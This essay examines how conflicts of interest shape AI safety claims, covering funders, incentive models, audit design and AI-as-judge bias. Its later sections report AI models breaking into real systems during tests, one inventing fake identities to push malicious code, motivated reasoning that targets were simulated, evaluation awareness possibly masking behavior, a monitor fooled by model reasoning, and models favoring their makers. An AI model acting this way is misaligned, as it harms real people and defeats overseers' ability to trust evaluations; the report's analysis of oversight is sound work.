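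MIRI's accounts give some reason to doubt that money drives its views. Its donations halved from $1.2 million in 2023 to about $600,000 in 2024. That year it earned more from its investments than from donors and paid for most of its $6.5 million of spending out of reserves. Yudkowsky's pay still rose slightly in 2024, from $573,477 in 2023. But it averaged about $138,000 in the nine other tax returns that Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* counts, and he was already warning about AI in those years. MIRI will eventually need donors who share its worries, though, because at the end of 2024 it had only enough reserves for about three more years of spending at that year's rate.

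Yudkowsky has also changed MIRI's direction twice. He helped found it in 2000 to build advanced AI, then shifted his focus to AI's dangers. In the early 2020s he decided that technical research would not be finished in time and that MIRI should warn the public. He says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind again. But he became more alarmed each time, so these changes don't show that he would be as willing to become less alarmed.

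Academics and authors have stakes as well. Yoshua Bengio launched a safety nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, though he had already put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent two years earlier. Also in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. The two books contradict each other, but a publisher would probably have found either harder to sell if it had argued that the risk was around 5 percent.

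### Safety money that comes from AI

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the funder expected to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. It had already given $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

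Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close ties to AI companies. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, whose Anthropic shares are worth about $20 billion. He and her brother Dario were once roommates, according to Fortune (2025). In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Dario then worked, and disclosed these relationships. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the promise to pause, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, a conflict of interest that Transformer discloses.

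Another funder of safety groups, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But he expects people newly rich from Anthropic and OpenAI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if they give quickly. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for checking AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

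A safety group that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff gains when people worry about AI, but it loses if they worry enough to shut Anthropic down. So it has a reason to say that the danger is serious and that good testing can manage it, which is close to Amodei's view. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could also have turned her down because it thought her campaign wouldn't work.

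Some groups try to avoid the problem. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Transformer found no published policy at MIRI or the Center for AI Safety on gifts from developers' staff. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless organized the MisAnthropic Statement.

Several prominent safety researchers turned against Anthropic just as its staff were about to have billions to give away, which is hard to explain if critics are motivated only by money. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler has a smaller stake of his own, because he co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

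### Investors and rivals

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" while he was the White House's AI adviser, had much more at stake. He sold some holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, when he entered government. But Michigan Public (2025) reports that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. He held them under ethics waivers that Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called a "sham". The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists the AI coding start-up Replit among Craft's investments.

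OpenAI, Anthropic and a few people including Altman and Marc Andreessen gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is almost 28 times what MIRI spent in 2024. The money supported more than one side. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that two rival networks, one backed by OpenAI's president and the other by donors including Amodei, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

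Rivals also gain from criticizing one another. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing a different kind of AI from today's chatbots, so he benefits if investors decide that chatbots are a dead end. Altman benefits if customers decide that Anthropic exaggerates.

### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Sacks's investments may explain why he attacked Anthropic, but whether he was right depends on which rules Anthropic asked for and whom they would have hurt. Likewise, Yudkowsky's salary doesn't show that AI is safe.

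In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for a common form of this mistake, in which people assume that someone is wrong and then explain what led him to the error. Roman Yampolskiy's argument about AI skeptics' stock options comes close to it.

Motive matters when listeners can't check a claim themselves. If an Anthropic researcher publishes a mathematical proof and a computer verifies it, readers can accept it without knowing whether she owns shares in the company. But when she says that unpublished tests found nothing alarming, listeners need to judge how likely she would be to say the same thing if the results had been bad.

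Even then, motive is only part of the evidence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) suggests that a layperson choosing between experts should consider their arguments, how many other experts agree, how people who assess experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers ask similar questions.

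Some people think arguments about bias are too flexible to be worth making. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that someone can always find a bias on either side. People may support a moon colony because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike technology. The people most affected by an issue have more at stake but also know more about it, so it is unclear whether to trust them more or less than others.

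Alexander still allows the argument when it tells listeners something surprising, when someone can measure the bias, or when a less biased source is available. "Altman runs an AI company" doesn't meet the first condition, because everyone knows it, but "The maker of this model paid for this safety review" may. The second condition is harder to meet, since surveys have found no clear gap between researchers in industry and in universities.

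### How much to discount a claim

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is an even chance that developers can make a certain AI system safe. A neutral expert says "safe" 80 percent of the time if it is and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. For a developer with a stake, those figures are 95 percent and 70 percent.

If 100 out of 200 such systems can be made safe, the developer calls 95 of those safe, along with 70 of the other 100. Its "safe" verdicts are therefore right 95 times out of 165, or 58 percent of the time. It calls the remaining 35 systems unsafe, but 5 of them, or 14 percent, can be made safe.

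The table adds a developer that sometimes profits from warnings, and an unbiased outsider who knows little.

| Speaker | Says "safe" if it is | Says "safe" if it isn't | Chance of safety after "safe" | Chance of safety after "unsafe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Developer that gains only by reassuring | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Developer that can also gain by warning | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
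| Neutral outsider who knows little | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

A warning from the developer in the second row is stronger evidence of danger than one from the neutral expert, because that developer rarely gives one. In the third row, where warnings are also profitable, the developer warns 40 percent of the time when the system is safe and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, so its warning lowers the chance of safety only to 40 percent. A developer's warning should therefore count for less if warnings are profitable for that developer. A warning from Nvidia, whose chief executive has said he never worries about AI catastrophe, would probably belong in the second row, while one from Anthropic, which won business with its alarm about Mythos, may be closer to the third.

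The last row shows that a motive can matter less than knowledge. The biased developer's reassurance is still slightly better evidence than reassurance from an honest outsider who can barely tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

In every row, a developer's statement that its system is "safe" also raises the chance that the system is safe. If the developer said "safe" every time, that chance would stay at 50 percent. Cynics who treat a company's reassurance as a sign of danger are discounting too much, unless they think the company reassures people more often when its system is unsafe.

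The same calculation works for critics. Suppose a group like MIRI warns about 95 percent of unsafe systems and 70 percent of safe ones. If a system initially had a 50 percent chance of being safe, the group's warning would lower that chance only to 42 percent, but its calling the system safe would raise it to 86 percent.

Nobody has measured these rates for any developer or critic. Someone who distrusts the developer might guess that it says "safe" 90 percent of the time when its system isn't, and its reassurance would then raise the chance that the system is safe only to 51 percent. The calculation can't show whether that guess is right, but a person who states both rates before hearing the developer can't later dismiss both its reassurances and its warnings as worthless, unless the two rates are the same.

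### When many speakers share an incentive

If five developers all say AGI is safe, they sound more convincing than one, but how much more convincing depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose first that the five make their mistakes independently. Each verdict of "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 95/70, or about 1.36. Five such verdicts multiply the odds by 4.6, which raises the chance of safety from 50 to 82 percent, about as much as one neutral expert would.

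Now suppose the developers share an incentive, such as a race for investors. Half the time the pressure is so strong that they all say "safe" whatever they have found. The rest of the time each judges independently, saying "safe" 90 percent of the time if the system is safe and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. Each developer still says "safe" 95 percent of the time when the system is safe and 70 percent of the time when it isn't, but their agreement is now much weaker evidence of safety.

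| Developers who all say "safe" | Chance of safety if their mistakes are independent | Chance of safety if they share the pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 82% | 61% |
| 10 | 95% | 57% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 53% |

If twenty developers are under the same pressure, their agreement is less convincing than one developer's opinion. At least one of twenty people judging freely would probably have disagreed, so their unanimity suggests that the pressure influenced their judgment.

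Goldman warned laypeople against simply counting experts who don't think independently. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that an extra expert who isn't independent can still add some evidence. The example supports both of them, since the claims of five developers under shared pressure are slightly better evidence than the claim of one, but much weaker than the claims of five independent developers. The same discount applies to ten safety groups that warn of disaster and all rely on Coefficient for money.

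*Living with Ignorance* (Guerrero, 2016) asks whether laypeople's situation is hopeless when all the available experts may be biased. It isn't necessarily hopeless if the experts' biases differ. If the reassuring developer and the alarmed safety group in the earlier examples judged independently and both said "safe", the chance of safety would be 89 percent, higher than after hearing from the neutral expert.

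A single dissenter can also make the others more credible. If four of the five developers who may be under shared pressure say "safe" and one says "unsafe", the chance of safety is 81 percent, compared with 61 percent when all five say "safe". The warning is evidence against safety, but it shows that the developers were free to give one. The effect would be smaller in practice, because pressure is rarely all or nothing and the dissenter may be braver than the rest.

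## What makes a safety claim from an interested party worth believing?

Discounting a developer's claims protects listeners from its bias but doesn't tell them how safe the models are. To learn that, they need claims that would be hard to make if they were false, either because the speaker would face consequences or because someone else has checked.

### When words cost nothing

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from an interested speaker when lying carries no penalty and nobody can check the speaker's claims. Economists call such speech cheap talk.

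Suppose a developer knows how much trust its model deserves on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. The public wants to give the model exactly the trust it deserves, but the developer always wants 10 points more. If the public believed exact scores, a developer whose model deserved 60 would claim 70. The public would learn to subtract 10, the developer would then claim 80, and soon the scores would no longer be informative.

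Vaguer claims can still be credible. Suppose a developer wants 10 more points of trust than its model deserves on a scale of 0 to 100. It can say only "poor", meaning a score below 30, or "good", meaning a score above 30, and the public responds with the average of each range, 15 or 65. If the model deserves 20, the developer would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "poor". If the model deserves 40, the developer would like 50, so it truthfully says "good". A developer that wanted only 5 extra points could credibly use three labels. If it wanted 25 or more, no label would be credible, and the public should ignore whatever it said.

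A developer's broad statement that a model is too dangerous to release can be informative even if its precise estimate of a 2 percent risk isn't. But Crawford and Sobel assume that listeners know the direction and size of the speaker's bias. Listeners know neither about a company that can profit from alarm as well as from reassurance.

### What a costly act shows

Actions can be more informative than words, but only if they are harder for people who would be faking. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that employers can infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to finish.

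Suppose, with made-up numbers, that delaying a model costs any developer $5 billion in sales, and that a reputation for caution is worth $3 billion. A careless developer would lose $2 billion by delaying. A careful one also values the extra safety at $3 billion, so it would come out $1 billion ahead. Only the careful developer would delay, so the public could infer from a delay that the developer is careful. But if the reputation were worth $6 billion, the careless developer would delay too, and the public could no longer make that inference.

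Anthropic's six-week training delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because the delay didn't hurt the company in the market. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence too, since even a careless company might have had legal reasons to stop. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence, because the company lost its federal customers over it and a careless company would probably have signed. But the refusal shows only that Anthropic would give up business to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons. A sacrifice like this can show that a company means what it says, but the company may still be wrong about whether its safety measures work.

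Published failures can help answer that second question. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as fake, and that "we should have avoided making such strong claims". It also admitted that it had no warning of misbehavior this severe from its pre-release tests. One of its new monitors would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

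A company that cared only about its image would hardly have volunteered news of the break-ins two months before selling shares. But outsiders deserve part of the credit. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth break-in, which the company found while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Admitting the conflict

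The easiest remedy is to make people declare their interests. In a 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether an adviser's disclosure protects the person receiving the advice.

Student estimators looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance and guessed its value. Student advisers, who could examine the jar up close, suggested a figure to them. The estimators earned money for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only some estimators knew about this conflict.

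| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, without the estimator knowing | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, with the estimator knowing | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew of the conflict took about $6 off the suggestion instead of about $3, but their advisers had suggested $4 more, so their guesses were worse than those of estimators who didn't know about it. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, and that they may also feel freer to mislead someone they have warned.

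The students had no reputations to protect and would never advise the same person again, so the effect may be smaller among professionals. Disclosure can also help when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often turned them down to have nothing to declare. An AI developer can't avoid its conflict, because it owns the product it is assessing. A line about the company's commercial interest is therefore unlikely to make the rest of a safety report more accurate, and could make it less so.

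### Changing who pays the checker

The best evidence for a stronger remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year trial with the state regulator, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules.

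Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so differences in knowledge between auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

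Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus together, the trial can't show which mattered most. The trial also had two advantages that AI lacks. An engineer can measure smoke from a chimney twice, and the regulator could shut down a plant that failed.

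### Who checks the AI companies

No AI company works under anything like the Gujarat rules. The most prominent public checker, the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute (AISI), tests some models before release, and as a trusted partner it can switch off filters that ordinary users can't. It has also tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with its American counterpart. But in 2025 AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

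METR refuses money from AI companies, but that hasn't always left it free to publish what it wants. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

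A company's power to veto safety reviews matters even for the reviews it lets through, because readers see only those. Doctors likewise see only the drug trials that a manufacturer published. If a company blocked one review in three, it could truthfully print "no redactions" on the other two.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays it | What the checked company can do about bad findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
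| Gujarat auditor, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hire someone else next year |
| Gujarat auditor, new rules | Random draw | A central fund | Clean up |
| METR, October 2026 review | Anthropic | METR's own donors | Redact or block the review |
| AISI | The institute, if the company agrees | British taxpayers | Stop giving it early access |

METR got better terms for its next assignment, an investigation of the four break-ins. Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs.

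Commercial testing firms that hope for repeat business have a reason to be polite about developers. Irregular, a firm that works with Anthropic, was still investigating after the July disclosures when it praised the company's "collaboration and transparency" and looked forward to more work together, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The praise may have been sincere.

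Evaluators placed permanently inside a company, as Anthropic now allows, can see much more. But they may also come to like the people they check, and loyalty could bias them as it can bias staff. One way to limit this bias is to cap how long evaluators stay, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its own inspectors stationed at power plants. Plant owners cover most of the commission's budget through fees, but they can't choose the inspectors or withhold the fees if they dislike one.

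Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, founded an institute in 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. The institute proposes four levels of audit. The lowest is limited outside testing, which is roughly what happens now, and the highest is thorough enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. An academic quoted in University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* wants outsiders to examine training as well as finished models, and says this should be a condition of the coordinated slowdown Anthropic has asked for.

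These proposals mostly concern access and standards. The Gujarat trial suggests that who chooses and pays the evaluators deserves as much attention. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a regulator could assign a different evaluator to each major model and pay it from the fund. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the tests.

### One event, two accounts

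In July 2026 AISI asked AI agents to break into a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving them connected to the internet and switching off the developers' cyber safeguards. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

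The institute also blamed itself for errors in its instructions that had made some tasks look impossible without breaking the rules, for not watching the runs live, and for being slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. An evaluator has a reputation to protect too, so this admission went against its own interest.

Anthropic's first reaction emphasized the testing, saying the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI said at the time that it couldn't yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic had been less careful five days earlier about break-ins by its own models, when it accepted the models' statements about what they believed.

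On October 23 both organizations published longer investigations, and by then they agreed on most of the facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorized actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. This matches the institute's count of ten, which includes the single GPT-5.6 Sol run. Anthropic didn't play down what its model had done, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

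In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation for the institute. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

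The researchers also asked several models whether the maintainer was real, and checked the answers for 15 kinds of bad argument. Mythos 5 used them most often. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. All the bad arguments were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

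Anthropic and the institute differ on why newer models did better. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

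Each side gave the explanation to be expected from its position. Anthropic sells the newer models, and the institute exists to find problems that companies miss. But they also know different things, since Anthropic can examine how it trained the models and the institute says it lacks that information. Anthropic has also published a result less favorable to its models than the institute's. Its September study of its own break-ins, which used a different simulated scenario, reported that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, far more often than in the institute's later tests.

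Better experiments could settle the disagreement, for example by showing how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how much such suspicion affects behavior. For its later model Mythos 5.2, the company reported that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, but it did not report how much less safe the model would be without that awareness.

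The two reports aren't fully independent, because the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### Boards that can say no

Outside checks accomplish little if nobody inside the company has the power to act on a bad result. On paper, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given that power to people who are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

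Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't itself stop a release, but a board with a majority of trust appointees can. The trustees have less reason than the founders to care about next month's share price. The founders' own votes could supply the shareholder majority needed to dissolve the trust, provided the votes are counted in the usual way. But all seven would have to agree, so one founder who sided with the trustees could block this route. That safeguard is real but weaker than it sounds, because the seven have worked together for years, own similar fortunes and face the same pressures.

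The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers. It appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them at any time. Its safety committee can halt a release, and under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began in October 2025. The foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and a long pause could wipe out much of the money it means to give away.

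OpenAI's earlier board showed that formal power may be weak in practice. On November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

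The dispute was about trust in Altman, not a particular dangerous model, and employees had reasons besides money to support him. But the directors had the legal right to dismiss him and still couldn't keep him out. Anthropic's trustees might have the same difficulty if they tried to stop a release that 5,300 shareholding employees wanted.

### AI models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use AI to check AI. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. AISI ran its 100 scenarios using Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the eight models it was testing. If AI models favor the companies that made them, these checks could reintroduce the developer's bias.

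In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favor their own makers when discussing the news. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about them, using 25 prompts. Other models then scored how favorable each answer was. After adjusting for how bad each story was and how favorable each model was to all companies, they measured how much more favorably each company's models treated their own maker.

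On a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (total favoritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favoritism. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's models were about 0.6 points more favorable to xAI, and OpenAI's about 0.14 points more favorable to OpenAI. In one example, the researchers gave Grok 4.3 a post about an earlier Grok looking up Elon Musk's views before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Grok replied "No changes needed" when they asked how a user should treat xAI differently.

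Nobody reading a single answer could detect a difference as small as OpenAI's, but hundreds of millions of people use these models. The study doesn't show that any company wanted the bias. A company might have trained it in deliberately or introduced it by accident through employees' writing, or a model might have developed it by itself. The newest models from the four companies were the least biased, which could mean the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at detecting tests.

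The models that scored the answers showed no favoritism, but the researchers hadn't told them which company's model wrote each one. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that this information can change the grades. They asked coding agents to grade answers that were labeled with different models' names but all came from the same model. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labeled as an older Claude's than to those labeled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Asking for fair grades removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

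Evaluators can therefore reduce the problem by removing names and having models from rival companies grade the same material. Removing names won't always be possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", and Claude could hardly review Anthropic's case that its models are safe without knowing the case was Anthropic's.
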